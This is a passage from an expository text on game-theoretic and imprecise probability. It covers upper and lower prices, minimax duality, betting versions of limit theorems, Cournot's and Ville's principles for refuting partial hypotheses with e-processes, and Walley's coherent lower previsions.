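- $\overline{E}(X+Y)\le\overline{E}(X)+\overline{E}(Y)$, and the inequality is reversed for lower prices.
- Multiplying a payoff by a non-negative number multiplies both prices by it, and adding a constant to the payoff adds it to both prices.
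- If $X$ never pays more than $Y$, then neither of its prices exceeds the corresponding price of $Y$.

Frongillo shows that the rules for adding a constant and for comparing two payoffs don't require coherence and hold whatever bets are on offer. The lower price can exceed the upper price, however, if no single permitted bet guarantees Skeptic a gain but a combination of two would.

Coherence also explains why the definition of the upper price did not mention debt. If Skeptic's capital fell below 0, Reality could keep it there until the end. A strategy that is certain to cover a ticket paying 0 or 1 therefore never goes into debt, at least in a game with a fixed number of rounds. So the games that define upper probabilities are the same games in which capital measures evidence.

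### What a forecast can leave open

Under the noisy copying rule, the free bit arrives first. Forecaster then prices a 1 in the next position, the copy, at 0.9 if the free bit is 1 and at 0.1 if it is 0. Before the free bit is known, a ticket on "the copy is 1" has an upper price of 0.9 and a lower price of 0.1, since Reality may choose either value for the free bit. A ticket on "the copy is wrong" has an exact price of 0.1, because that is its price in both cases. No bet is offered on the free bit itself, so a payoff that depends only on that bit has its largest value as its upper price and its smallest value as its lower price.

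Forecaster's future announcements can be signals too. A ticket on rain tomorrow may have no price today, and there may be no way to know tomorrow's forecast. But the difference between the ticket's payoff and tomorrow's forecast price has an exact price of 0 today, because Skeptic can wait for the forecast and then trade at that price. Frongillo treats Forecaster and Reality as a single opponent because a guarantee for the bettor has to hold even if they conspire.

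Suppose a forecast prices the mean of an outcome $y$ at 0 but gives no distribution, and $y$ can be any number from −1 to 1. Skeptic's capital after one round is a straight-line function of $y$, so only straight-line payoffs have exact prices. Frongillo works out the prices of $y^3$. The line $\tfrac14+\tfrac34y$ touches the curve at $y=-\tfrac12$, meets it again at $y=1$, and lies above it everywhere else in the range, which gives an upper price of $\tfrac14$. By symmetry, the lower price is $-\tfrac14$. The payoff $y^2$, which measures spread, has lower and upper prices of 0 and 1, which are its smallest and largest possible values, so the forecast doesn't narrow its range.

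If the outcome $y$ can be any real number, pricing its mean constrains the probabilities of events even less. The payoff from any bet at that price is a sloping line that falls without limit in one direction, so the bettor risks unlimited debt, and covering a ticket on $y=5$ costs the full 1. Even a forecast mean of 0 allows $y=5$ to be very likely, since a distribution that gives 5 a probability of 0.99 and −495 a probability of 0.01 has mean 0.

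**A mean and a variance.** Forecaster can also put a price $v$ on the squared distance of $y$ from its announced mean $c$. Skeptic's capital can then follow a parabola, which need not go below zero anywhere. Starting with $1/k^2$ and buying $1/(k^2v)$ of the squared distance, Skeptic finishes with

$$\frac{1}{k^2}+\frac{(y-c)^2-v}{k^2v}=\frac{(y-c)^2}{k^2v}.$$

This is at least 1 whenever $y$ is $k$ or more standard deviations from $c$, so that event has an upper probability of at most $1/k^2$. This is Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on large deviations, expressed as a bet. There are still no direct bets on the outcome's skewness or on a particular value.

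If Skeptic may buy the squared distance but not sell it, $v$ is only an upper limit on the variance. Skeptic then cannot profit when outcomes vary less than forecast, but the bound above still holds because Skeptic's strategy for it only requires buying.

In *Randomness Is Inherently Imprecise* (de Cooman and De Bock, 2021), Forecaster announces an interval instead of a single probability for an outcome of 0 or 1. A ticket on either outcome pays 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. If the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.6, Skeptic can buy tickets on a 1 for no less than 0.6 and sell them for no more than 0.3. The upper price of any payoff is its largest expectation as the probability of a 1 ranges over the interval, so the upper price is 0.6 for a ticket on a 1 and 0.7 for a ticket on a 0.

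A narrower interval exposes Forecaster to more bets. An interval of zero width is an ordinary probability. The interval from 0 to 1 lets Skeptic buy only at 1 and sell only at 0, and neither trade can make money, so the outcome might as well be a signal without a price.

**A market in only some securities.** Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth 80, 100 or 120 tomorrow, with no interest. An option to buy it tomorrow at 100 pays 20 if the share reaches 120 and nothing otherwise. This is the earlier three-outcome example multiplied by 20, so if only the share trades, the option's price can be anything from 0 to 10. If the option also trades, say at 6, every payoff that depends on tomorrow's share price has an exact price.

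How often traders can trade matters as much as what they can trade. Erreygers (2026), in *Allowing for Imprecision in the Game-theoretic Characterisation of the Poisson Process*, studies a running count of events, such as calls to a switchboard. Forecaster announces bounds on the rate of events, and the only securities are based on the count. If the bounds are 2 and 3 calls an hour, a trader can buy a security that pays the number of calls in the next two hours at a price of 6, or sell it at a price of 4. No security on offer pays specifically for "exactly five calls", but the trader can change stakes at any moment, including after each call.

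When the two bounds coincide, this freedom lets the prices determine the whole probability distribution. By a theorem of Watanabe's, the only probability law that makes all the bets fair is then the Poisson process, the standard model of events that arrive independently at a constant rate. In the earlier examples, the mean was priced only once, which left nearly everything else about the distribution open. Pricing it continuously is enough because, roughly speaking, a short enough interval contains either one call or none, and the mean of such an outcome determines its distribution.

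### Betting first or choosing probabilities first

In the worked example, the upper price equalled the largest expectation among the distributions that agreed with the forecast. To find out when this holds in general, Frongillo sets up a game between two players, Gambler and World. Gambler is Skeptic under another name, and World combines Reality with Forecaster. Gambler chooses a betting strategy with gain $Z$, and World chooses a probability measure $P$. World tries to make the average of $X-Z$ under $P$ as large as possible, where $X$ is the payoff, and Gambler tries to make it as small as possible.

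Three prices come from different rules for World:

$$\sup_{P\ \text{compatible}}E_P(X)\ \le\ \sup_P\inf_Z E_P(X-Z)\ \le\ \inf_Z\sup_P E_P(X-Z)=\overline{E}(X).$$

On the left, World must choose a compatible measure, one under which no available bet makes money on average. In the middle, World may choose any measure but must reveal it before Gambler bets. On the right, Gambler bets first and World replies. World does no better by randomising than by picking the worst outcome, so this price is the upper price. Each step gives World more freedom or more information, so the prices never fall from left to right.

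All three are $\tfrac12$ in the example. If World reveals a measure whose mean is not 1, Gambler can bet on the error without limit and make World's score as low as desired. World therefore keeps the mean at 1 and does best by giving the outcome 2 a probability of $\tfrac12$. If Gambler goes first, a stake of $\tfrac12$ holds World to the same score.

The prices can differ if the rules for stakes change. Suppose Gambler may buy or sell at most a quarter of a ticket. World can announce that the outcome is certain to be 2, lose only $\tfrac14$ to Gambler's bet and keep a score of $\tfrac34$, although no compatible measure gives World more than $\tfrac12$. The middle and right prices are both $\tfrac34$. Frongillo proves that the left and middle prices agree for payoffs that are bounded above if Gambler may decline to bet and may scale up any bet without limit. World then loses too much by announcing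 an incompatible measure.

The game can also be played without the limit but with whole tickets only. If World goes first, nothing changes, since Gambler can still punish a wrong mean by buying enough whole tickets. If Gambler goes first, neither buying one ticket nor staying out guarantees that World scores less than 1, so the upper price rises to 1 while the other two prices stay at $\tfrac12$. When the middle and right-hand prices are equal, the equality is called minimax duality. With finitely many outcomes, it holds for every payoff if the available bets form a convex set, meaning that Gambler can also make any mixture of two available bets.

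When there are infinitely many outcomes, an event's upper price can exceed its probability under every compatible measure. In another of Frongillo's examples, the outcome $y$ lies between 0 and 1 and its mean is priced at 0. The only compatible measure puts all its probability on $y = 0$, so the event "$y$ is above 0" has probability 0. Its upper price is 1, because however many tickets Gambler buys, World can choose a positive $y$ so small that they pay almost nothing. For any fixed $n$, however, the event "$y$ is at least $1/n$" has an upper price of 0, because Gambler can buy $n$ tickets at 0 each and receive at least 1 if the event happens.

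Suppose Forecaster also offers a ticket on "$y$ is above 0" at a price of 0. The compatible measure does not change, but the upper price of the event falls from 1 to 0. Two protocols can thus have the same set of compatible measures but different upper prices, so a credal set can omit information that matters to a bettor.

The gap closes if World may use finitely additive measures, which drop the usual rule that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of disjoint events must sum to the probability of their union. Such a measure can give probability 1 to $y > 0$ and also to $y < 1/n$ for every $n$. Frongillo concludes that game-theoretic probability in its most general form is a finitely additive theory.

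For ordinary measures, Frongillo gives several sets of conditions under which the upper price of a bounded payoff equals its largest compatible expectation. In one round, and assuming bets that Gambler can combine and scale freely, any of these is enough:

- The outcomes form a compact space, such as a closed interval, and the payoff is continuous.
- Gambler may make every bet that has no positive expectation under any measure in a given set.
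- All the bets are combinations of finitely many basic ones, and every single outcome has positive probability under at least one compatible measure.

The example with mean 0 fails the last condition because every compatible measure assigns probability zero to positive outcomes. A forecast of a mean strictly inside the range satisfies the condition, as does a forecast of a mean and a positive variance.

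Frongillo extends the last case to any fixed number of rounds, if the basic bets can lose only limited amounts and the outcomes and bets satisfy some technical conditions. For endless games, Shafer and Vovk proved a version that requires finitely many outcomes in each round and an extra continuity condition on the bets. A general theorem for infinite outcome sets is still open. Unlimited credit is also a problem in endless games, because a gambler can keep staking 1 on a fair coin until one unit ahead. This eventually happens with probability 1, so even the fair-coin probabilities would be incompatible with the fair-coin bets.

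A protocol cannot represent every set of probability measures. If each round has a price interval from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability of a 1 can vary between rounds within that interval, so a 1 followed by a 0 has an upper probability of $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. If the probability is unknown but the same in both rounds, that sequence has a probability of at most 0.25. Round-by-round intervals are therefore a weaker assumption than an unknown but constant probability.

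Where duality holds, results in one theory carry over to the other. For example, if a bound holds for every compatible measure, then a betting strategy exists with the matching guarantee. The same idea gives a version of Ville's theorem for sets of measures, which matters for deciding when data refute a partial hypothesis.

### Limit theorems with missing prices

The law of large numbers requires only forecasts of the mean. The earlier proof assumed nothing about the outcome except that the forecast error was at most 1 in size, so the same strategy works in the game with outcomes 0, 1 and 2. The upper probability that the average outcome fails to approach 1 is therefore 0, even though Forecaster never forecasts how often each value should occur.

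The frequency of 2s need not converge, because Reality can alternate ever longer stretches of 1s with ever longer stretches in which a fair coin chooses between 0 and 2, and no betting strategy should be expected to profit. But the frequency cannot stay above the upper price of $\tfrac12$ by any fixed amount unless Skeptic becomes infinitely rich. A ticket on 2 never pays more than $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(y-1)$, so the frequency of 2s is at most $\tfrac12$ plus half the average error, which tends to 0.

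For finite games, Frongillo derives a betting form of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds the chance that many small errors add up to a large one. If each error lies between −1 and 1, the upper probability that $T$ errors add up to at least $r$ is at most $e^{-r^2/(2T)}$. In 1,000 rounds of the three-outcome game, an average of 1.1 or more has an upper probability of at most $e^{-5}$, about 0.0067. Skeptic can therefore turn 1 unit of capital into nearly 150 if this happens, and needs only to buy tickets, not sell them. The duality argument proves that such a strategy exists without constructing it, but Shafer and Vovk had already given an explicit one for this case.

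These theorems can hold even where duality fails. When the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and its mean is priced at 0 in every round, the upper probability that the average does not tend to 0 is still 0, as in the ordinary theory. Frongillo suggests that duality may hold more widely for events that depend only on the distant future.

The central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small errors follows a bell-shaped curve, requires forecasts of more than the means. In the three-outcome game, Reality can stay consistent with the forecasts either by choosing 1 every time, so that the errors always add up to 0, or by tossing a fair coin to choose between 0 and 2, which spreads the sum out.

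Pricing the variance as well as the mean still isn't enough to bring the upper and lower probabilities close to the bell curve if single outcomes can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the mean is 0 and the variance 1, and each outcome is 100 or −100 with a probability of 1 in 20,000 each, and otherwise 0. After 100 rounds, the sum is still exactly 0 with a probability of about 99 per cent. The sum's distribution does become bell-shaped after enough rounds, but for any number of rounds, some other distribution with the same mean and variance needs more. Frongillo therefore also limits the size of each outcome. With this limit, if the total variance is known closely enough, the upper and lower probabilities both approach the bell curve, with an error of order $(\log n)/n^{1/4}$ after $n$ rounds.

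## Cournot's principle and the refutation of a partial hypothesis

If a forecaster gives rain a 40 per cent chance, neither a wet day nor a dry one contradicts the forecast. Cournot's principle connects probabilities with events through probabilities close to zero or one. Its strong form is that an event of very small probability, named in advance, will not happen on a particular trial. The weak form is only that such an event happens rarely over many trials.

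Both forms of Cournot's principle assume that the event has a probability. A partial hypothesis gives many events no probability, so deciding when data refute such a hypothesis requires a version of the principle stated in terms of bets.

### From Bernoulli to Kolmogorov

In *Ars Conjectandi*, published posthumously in 1713, Jacob Bernoulli proved that the frequency of an event in a long enough series of independent trials is very likely to be close to its probability. He argued that people could treat such a high probability as "moral certainty". *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) traces this idea from Bernoulli to the French mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot. Cournot wrote in 1843 that a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but that this was physically impossible because its probability was vanishingly small. He seems to have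 been the first to hold that probability theory gets its empirical meaning only by ruling out such events.

Émile Borel and Paul Lévy took up this view in France, and Borel eventually called the principle "the only law of chance". Lévy thought the notion of equally likely cases was enough for the mathematics, but that probabilities remained subjective until someone treated very unlikely events as impossible.

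Andrei Kolmogorov devoted two pages of his 1933 *Grundbegriffe*, the book that gave probability its modern axioms, to how the theory applies to the world. Shafer and Vovk (2003) translate them in full in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. Kolmogorov's Principle A is that over many repetitions one can be practically certain that an event's frequency will be close to its probability. Principle B is the strong form of Cournot's principle. Mathematicians adopted the axioms and largely ignored the two pages. Maurice Fréchet later introduced the name "Cournot's principle", and Bruno de Finetti brought it into English in 1951 to ridicule it.

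The Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov stated the principle in its weak form, which implies that frequencies are *usually* close to probabilities. But a statistician with a single set of data has to assume that they are close in that set, which is the strong form. Refuting a hypothesis with such data requires the strong form for the same reason.

### Is there any other link to the world?

The case for Cournot's principle as probability's only link to the world has five steps:

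1. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with the event happening and with it not happening.
2. The theorems of probability only turn probabilities into other probabilities. Even Bernoulli's theorem concludes that the frequency will *probably* be close to the probability.
3. To predict what will happen, we therefore need a rule from outside the mathematics that treats some probabilities as certainties.
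4. The rule can apply only to probabilities near 0 or 1. If it ruled out every event with a probability of 0.4 or less, it would rule out all three outcomes of a trial whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, although one of them must happen.
5. Such a rule is enough, because moderate probabilities have nearly certain consequences over many trials.

If a coin is fair, the proportion of heads in 10,000 tosses will be between 0.48 and 0.52 with probability above 0.9999. The naturalist Buffon regarded a probability of 0.9999 as moral certainty, so by his standard the hypothesis that the coin is fair implies a definite prediction that the proportion will fall in this range.

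That calculation multiplies the probabilities of separate tosses. Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, points out that this rule held by definition when probability meant counting equally likely cases, but that under the modern axioms it is a further assumption about the experiment. Galvan therefore includes the multiplication rule in Cournot's principle, whereas Kolmogorov relied on Principle A. The betting game needs neither, because its proof of the law of large numbers used only the price announced in each round.

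The word "only" is more controversial. John Venn and other British writers defined probability as frequency, so they saw no need for a principle connecting the two. For de Finetti, a probability is the price at which a person is willing to bet, and it has that meaning whatever happens. He agreed that one should act as if very improbable events will not happen, but thought this followed trivially from what a probability is.

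De Finetti's reply explains what a probability means but not how to test it. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, separates coherence from agreement with reality. Coherence requires that no system of bets can guarantee the forecaster a loss. Agreement with reality also requires that an opponent who can lose only a tiny amount does not make a substantial gain. Someone who forecasts a 99 per cent chance of rain every day in a desert can be coherent but will lose a great deal of money. The case for Cournot's principle as the only way to test probabilities is much stronger than the case for it as the only source of their meaning.

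### The objections, and what betting does about them

*A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer, 2018) replaces Cournot's principle with Ville's principle, which is that a betting strategy will not multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. The two principles are equivalent when a probability measure covers every event in question, because improbable events then correspond to large winnings. Ville's principle also applies when Forecaster prices only some quantities, but it faces the same objections as Cournot's.

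**Something improbable always happens.** Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$, yet every run of 100 tosses produces one such sequence. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries argued that a frequency far from the probability is just as unlikely as other unlikely things, and that its improbability doesn't settle whether it will actually happen. Defenders of the principle answer that it applies only to events named in advance.

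Betting makes this answer exact. To profit from the sequence that occurs, Skeptic must have bet on it beforehand. If Skeptic divides a capital of 1 equally among all $2^{100}$ sequences, one of the bets is certain to win, but that bet costs $2^{-100}$ and pays $2^{100}$ times its cost, so Skeptic ends with exactly 1. Skeptic therefore gains nothing from being certain that something improbable will happen.

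Part of von Kries's objection still holds, though. Even an event named in advance may happen by luck, and a Skeptic facing perfect forecasts can have up to a 1 per cent chance of reaching a capital of 100. Under both Cournot's principle and Ville's, we treat such luck as something that will not happen, so we will occasionally be wrong.

*Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (Gurevich and Passmore, 2011) discusses Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who for decades drew lots to decide which party would have the top line on the ballot. The Democrats won 40 of 41 draws. If the draws were fair, the probability of at least 40 wins was about 1 in 52 billion. The case raises the question of whether this result counts against the hypothesis of fair draws if nobody named the event beforehand.

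Gurevich and Passmore relax the requirement, asking only that the description be independent of the outcome. They count a description as independent if it is so short that someone could naturally have written it down in advance. "The clerk's own party won all the draws but one" qualifies, but a list of 41 assorted results does not.

With future data, Skeptic has to bet before seeing the outcome. Shafer notes that people can easily forget the words "in advance" in Cournot's principle, but nobody can carry out a betting strategy without first specifying it. With past data, we have to ask what a reasonable Skeptic would have bet on. If Skeptic had divided the capital equally among a million simple suspicions, including this one, the share bet on this one would have been multiplied by 52 billion, and the total capital by more than 50,000. The question is then how long the list of suspicions should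 have been. That is easier to discuss than whether a description is "independent", but someone still has to judge the right length after seeing the data.

**Choosing a threshold.** Bernoulli wanted magistrates to fix a level for moral certainty, perhaps 99/100 or 999/1000. Borel considered a probability of $10^{-6}$ negligible on the human scale, $10^{-15}$ on the terrestrial scale and $10^{-50}$ on the cosmic scale. A fixed threshold fails if people name too many events. If someone names 1,000 events that each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, at least one of them may well happen.

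Betting corrects for multiple testing automatically, as it did for the scientist who tested twenty factors, because a single success only brings back the total stake. Skeptic does not need a threshold to report the evidence, but anyone deciding whether to stop using a forecast does. Betting does not help choose that threshold, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Refuting a hypothesis where it names a price

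The test of a partial hypothesis uses only the bets the hypothesis offers. Under the copying rule, for example, Skeptic can profit from wrong copies but not from any pattern in the free bits.

A forecaster's revisions can be tested before the outcome is known. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster prices a ticket on rain on Friday at 0.2, then changes the price to 0.8 on Tuesday, 0.2 on Wednesday and 0.8 on Thursday. A Skeptic who expects these swings spends a capital of 1 on five tickets on Monday and sells them for 4 on Tuesday, then spends the 4 on twenty tickets on Wednesday and sells them for 16 on Thursday. Vovk proves that coherence alone cannot rule out any pattern of revisions, because new information might explain each change, but the betting test can still count Skeptic's sixteenfold gain as evidence against the forecaster.

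At the other extreme, the hypothesis "the probability of a 1 is somewhere between 0 and 1" allows no bet that can make money, so no data can refute it. Its survival is therefore not evidence for it.

### Seventy ones in a hundred bits

Suppose 70 of 100 bits are 1, and consider two hypotheses. The precise hypothesis is that each bit has probability 0.5 of being 1. The interval hypothesis is only that this probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in each round, and it may change from round to round.

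Skeptic suspects before the first bit that about 70 per cent will be 1s, and tunes the bets to that frequency. At a price $p$, the likelihood-ratio bet multiplies the capital by $0.7/p$ after a 1 and by $0.3/(1-p)$ after a 0. With $r$ ones in $n$ rounds, the capital is

$$K_n=\left(\frac{0.7}{p}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{0.3}{1-p}\right)^{n-r}.$$

Against the precise hypothesis, Skeptic buys at 0.5. Against the interval, the price is 0.6, and Skeptic spends a quarter of the capital on tickets in each round. Adding a wider interval for comparison gives these results:

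| Hypothesis | Buying price | Factor after a 1 | Factor after a 0 | Capital, 70 of 100 | Capital, 700 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | about 3,700 | about $5\times10^{35}$ |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.167 | 0.75 | about 8.7 | about 2.4 billion |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A hundred bits are enough to discredit the precise hypothesis by any ordinary standard. They also provide some evidence against the interval hypothesis, but the capital of 8.7 falls short of the 10 required for strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. Ten times as much data with the same frequency would decisively discredit the interval hypothesis too. If 70 per cent of the bits continue to be 1s, Skeptic needs about 56 rounds to reach a capital of 100 against the precise hypothesis, and about 213 against the interval. Someone who expects a frequency of 0.7 has no useful bet against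 the interval from 0.3 to 0.7.

Skeptic must choose the 0.7 before seeing the data. A Skeptic who suspects only that there will be too many 1s could divide the capital evenly among bets tuned to every frequency from 0.6 to 1. Against the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, this Skeptic's capital would be only about 2.4 after 100 bits but more than 200 million after 1,000, so Skeptic hardly needs a good initial guess when there is enough data.

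### One strategy against every member

The interval hypothesis corresponds to a huge set of probability measures, including every way of varying the probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as the sequence unfolds. The bet at 0.6 works against all of them. If the true probability of a 1 in some round is $r$, the average factor for that round is

$$\frac76\,r+\frac34\,(1-r)=\frac34+\frac5{12}\,r,$$

which is 1 when $r=0.6$ and less than 1 when $r$ is smaller. The capital is therefore a supermartingale under every member of the set, and if any member is correct, Skeptic has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100.

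A separate strategy for each member would not refute the hypothesis, because a defender could always switch to another member. Twenty free bits that are all 0 discredit the fair-coin version of the copying rule, but another measure in the same set gives that outcome probability 1. Gurevich and Passmore deal with this by counting an event as negligible only if its probability is below the threshold under every distribution the hypothesis allows.

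Frongillo's composite version of Ville's theorem connects such events with betting. Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of measures under which none of the bets on offer makes money on average in any round, and let $A$ be an event. Under the theorem's conditions,

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}P(A)=\inf\{\alpha>0:\ \text{some }\mathcal P\text{-supermartingale grows from }1\text{ to at least }1/\alpha\text{ on }A\}.$$

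Here a $\mathcal P$-supermartingale is a nonnegative process that is a supermartingale under every member of $\mathcal P$. The largest probability of $A$ under any member of $\mathcal P$ therefore determines how much a single strategy is guaranteed to win when $A$ happens.

One half of the proof shows that no member can give $A$ a probability above $\alpha$, because under every member Skeptic has probability at most $\alpha$ of multiplying his capital by $1/\alpha$ or more. The other half assumes minimax duality, under which the upper price of a ticket that pays 1 if $A$ happens equals $p$, the largest probability any member gives $A$. Skeptic can therefore start with any capital $p'$ slightly above $p$ and finish with at least 1 if $A$ happens. Multiplying every stake by $1/p'$ gives a strategy that starts with 1 and finishes with at least $1/p'$ if $A$ happens.

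For example, under the interval hypothesis, the event "at least 70 of the 100 bits are 1" has a probability of at most about 0.025, reached when every bit has a probability of 0.6 of being 1. A bet on this event can therefore turn Skeptic's capital of 1 into about 40 if it happens, far more than the 8.7 from the tuned bet. But this bet pays nothing if there are only 69 ones, whereas the tuned bet would still leave a capital of about 5.6. To set the threshold at exactly 70, Skeptic would have to be very lucky or choose it dishonestly after seeing the bits.

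The theorem covers only sets closed under switching, which means that following one member of $\mathcal P$ up to any step and another from then on must give a measure that is also in $\mathcal P$. The interval hypothesis satisfies this because it allows a probability of 0.4 in one round and 0.6 in the next. So do the exact and noisy copying rules, which place no constraint on the free bits. Frongillo's own proof covers games with a fixed number of rounds.

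The hypothesis "this coin has a probability of heads of either 0.4 or 0.6, the same on every toss" does not satisfy the condition. Suppose the coin gives 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Betting at a price of 0.6 with bets tuned to 0.5, Skeptic turns 1 into about 730 million. Skeptic does equally well in a separate game at a price of 0.4. Both members of the hypothesis have failed badly, but no single betting strategy of the usual kind can be relied on to detect this. Any bet that makes no money on average at both 0.4 and 0.6 also makes none at 0.5, because 0.5 is halfway between them. A fair coin typically gives about 500 heads, and against a fair coin such a strategy, starting from 1, has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100.

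The solution is to play both games and record the smaller of the two capitals. Whichever member is correct, this record never exceeds the capital against that member, so its average is at most 1 no matter when Skeptic stops. Statisticians call a non-negative record with this property under every member of a set an e-process. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that extending Ville's theorem to sets of measures in general requires e-processes.

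According to *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022), an event in an endless sequence can have probability zero under every measure in a set without any e-process growing to infinity when it happens. One example is the hypothesis that the bits will be 1 for some finite time and 0 ever after. For each $k$, the set contains the measure under which the first $k$ bits are certain to be 1 and the rest 0. An endless run of 1s has probability zero under every one of these measures. But no e-process can exceed 1 after $k$ ones, because one of the measures made those ones certain. So however many 1s Skeptic sees, he never has grounds for rejecting the claim that a 0 will eventually appear.

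To make the capital grow without limit, Skeptic needs tests that detect every sequence in the event in finite time, with a false-alarm probability that can be made arbitrarily small under all members at once.

### Continuing the test

With a capital of 8.7 against the interval hypothesis, Skeptic may well want more data. Under the classical form of Cournot's principle, the statistician names one event for a planned experiment, and the plan does not include extending the experiment because the results look promising. In the 1930s, Joseph Rhine's laboratory stopped testing each subject for extrasensory perception once the success rate looked statistically significant, and then combined the scores. The mathematician Joseph Albert Greenwood had to look for ways to correct for this.

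*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* distinguishes optional stopping (ending a fully planned experiment early) from optional continuation (using the results to decide whether to do more and what to do). Betting allows both, as long as Skeptic carries the capital forward. Skeptic may adjust the bets after 100 bits, and the experimenters may design a new experiment for which Forecaster announces new prices.

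If Skeptic keeps the same bets and the next 100 bits again contain 70 ones, the capital grows from 8.7 to about 75. If they contain only 60, it falls to about 0.9, and Skeptic must report 0.9 rather than 8.7, having bet the earlier capital and lost most of it. Statisticians may still treat 1 divided by the highest capital so far, here about 0.115, as a p-value, but that is a weaker kind of evidence than capital Skeptic still holds.

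So calling a hypothesis "refuted" means that someone considers the capital large enough, and more data may reverse that judgment. The exact copying rule is an exception, because a single wrong copy refutes it permanently.

### What replaces a refuted hypothesis

A winning bet against a complete probability measure comes with a successor. If Skeptic's final capital on data $y$ is $K(y)$, Shafer defines

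$$Q(y)=K(y)\,P(y).$$

The values of $Q$ are non-negative and add up to 1, because the strategy started with 1 and every bet was fair under $P$. $Q$ is therefore a probability distribution, and it fits the data better than $P$ by a factor of $K(y)$. For the bet against one half, $Q$ describes independent bits that are each 1 with probability 0.7.

An interval hypothesis allows many starting measures $P$. Starting with the constant probability of 0.6 again leads to 0.7. But if $P$ is the fair coin, which also belongs to the set, the values of $K(y)P(y)$ after 100 rounds add up to only about 0.014, so they are not a probability distribution.

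Skeptic's winnings also do not show that the bets were tuned to the correct frequency. With 700 1s in 1,000 bits, a bet tuned to 0.75 would also have won against the interval, raising Skeptic's capital to about 4 million. The interval's failure means that 1s were more common than it allowed. The true probability may be constant at 0.7, it may drift between 0.5 and 0.9, or it may not exist.

Skeptic can find which part of a hypothesis failed by keeping separate accounts. If Forecaster prices both a mean and a variance, and Skeptic bets on each with its own share of the capital, the price to reconsider is the one whose account grew. Prices on which Skeptic did not bet are neither confirmed nor refuted, so the failure of one part is no reason to drop the whole hypothesis.

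*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* suggests finding candidates for a successor by letting forecasters bet against one another on the data already collected. With 70 ones in 100 bits, the best constant forecast is 0.7. Forecasts between about 0.64 and 0.76 lose to it by a factor of at most 2, and those between about 0.59 and 0.80 by a factor of at most 15, the paper's limit for acceptable performance. These ranges describe only how well each forecast fits those 100 bits. Forecaster might then propose a new interval from 0.59 to 0.80, but Skeptic would have to start again with a capital of 1 and test it on new bits, because the old ones helped to choose it.

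## Imprecise probability trees: from local bounds to global ones

Skeptic can test an interval forecast one outcome at a time, but people who use such a forecast often care about several outcomes together. For example, they may want to know how likely three heads in a row are when each flip of a coin has a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. In principle, the answer follows from the definitions of upper and lower prices, but applying them directly means searching through every betting strategy. A theory that the statistician Peter Walley developed from a different starting point leads to a much easier calculation.

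### One person's buying and selling prices

Walley's theory starts with a single person and the gambles she would accept. To accept a gamble is to agree to receive its payoff, or to pay up if the payoff is negative. The payoffs are in units of utility, so that twice the amount is worth twice as much to her. De Cooman and Hermans list four rules that her choices should obey:

1. She rejects any gamble that might lose and cannot gain.
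2. She accepts any gamble that cannot lose.
3. If she accepts two gambles, she also accepts their sum.
4. If she accepts a gamble, she also accepts any non-negative multiple of it.

Her lower prevision for a gamble $X$ is the highest price at which she would buy it, and her upper prevision is the lowest price at which she would sell it:

$$\underline P(X)=\sup\{\alpha:\ \text{she accepts } X-\alpha\},\qquad \overline P(X)=\inf\{\alpha:\ \text{she accepts } \alpha-X\}.$$

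At prices between her buying and selling prices, she may refuse to trade. De Finetti's theory has no such gap, because it requires a single fair price for every gamble. At the other extreme, a person who knows nothing might accept only gambles on which she cannot lose. Her buying price for any gamble is then its smallest payoff, and her selling price is its largest.

Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* illustrates the rules with Jack, a game-show contestant about to draw a ball from an urn. The first prize pays 10,000 euros if the ball is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. The second pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. If Jack pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second, he spends 10,500 on two prizes that together pay at most 10,000.

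A less obvious mistake, which does not expose Jack to a certain loss, is to pay 5,000 for the first prize but refuse to sell the second for less than 6,000. Buying the first prize for 5,000 gains him 5,000, 0 or −5,000, depending on the colour, while selling the second for 5,000 gains him 5,000, 0 or −4,000. The sale is never worse than the purchase he has already agreed to, so rules 2 and 3 require him to accept it. Walley calls prices coherent if they already include all such consequences. Natural extension means working out only what a person's stated judgements commit her to under the rules.

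The theory puts prices on gambles because separate intervals for events can leave out some of what a person believes, as they did for tickets A and B on the repeated bits. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, considers someone who judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not to win, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgments put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. For this person, a gamble that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a draw has a lower prevision of 0, since a win is at least as likely as a draw. Someone who knew only the three intervals would have to allow for probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which would lower the prevision to −1/6. Coherent lower previsions keep this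 information because each one corresponds to exactly one closed, convex credal set.

### From one step to the whole tree

Reality's possible moves form a tree. Each node is a history of moves, and each path from the root to an end is a complete play of the game. De Cooman and Hermans treat Forecaster as the person in Walley's theory. She specifies which gambles on Reality's next move she accepts at every node. She holds all these beliefs at the start, and a gamble attached to a node is void unless Reality reaches that node. A tree with such beliefs at its nodes is called an imprecise probability tree.

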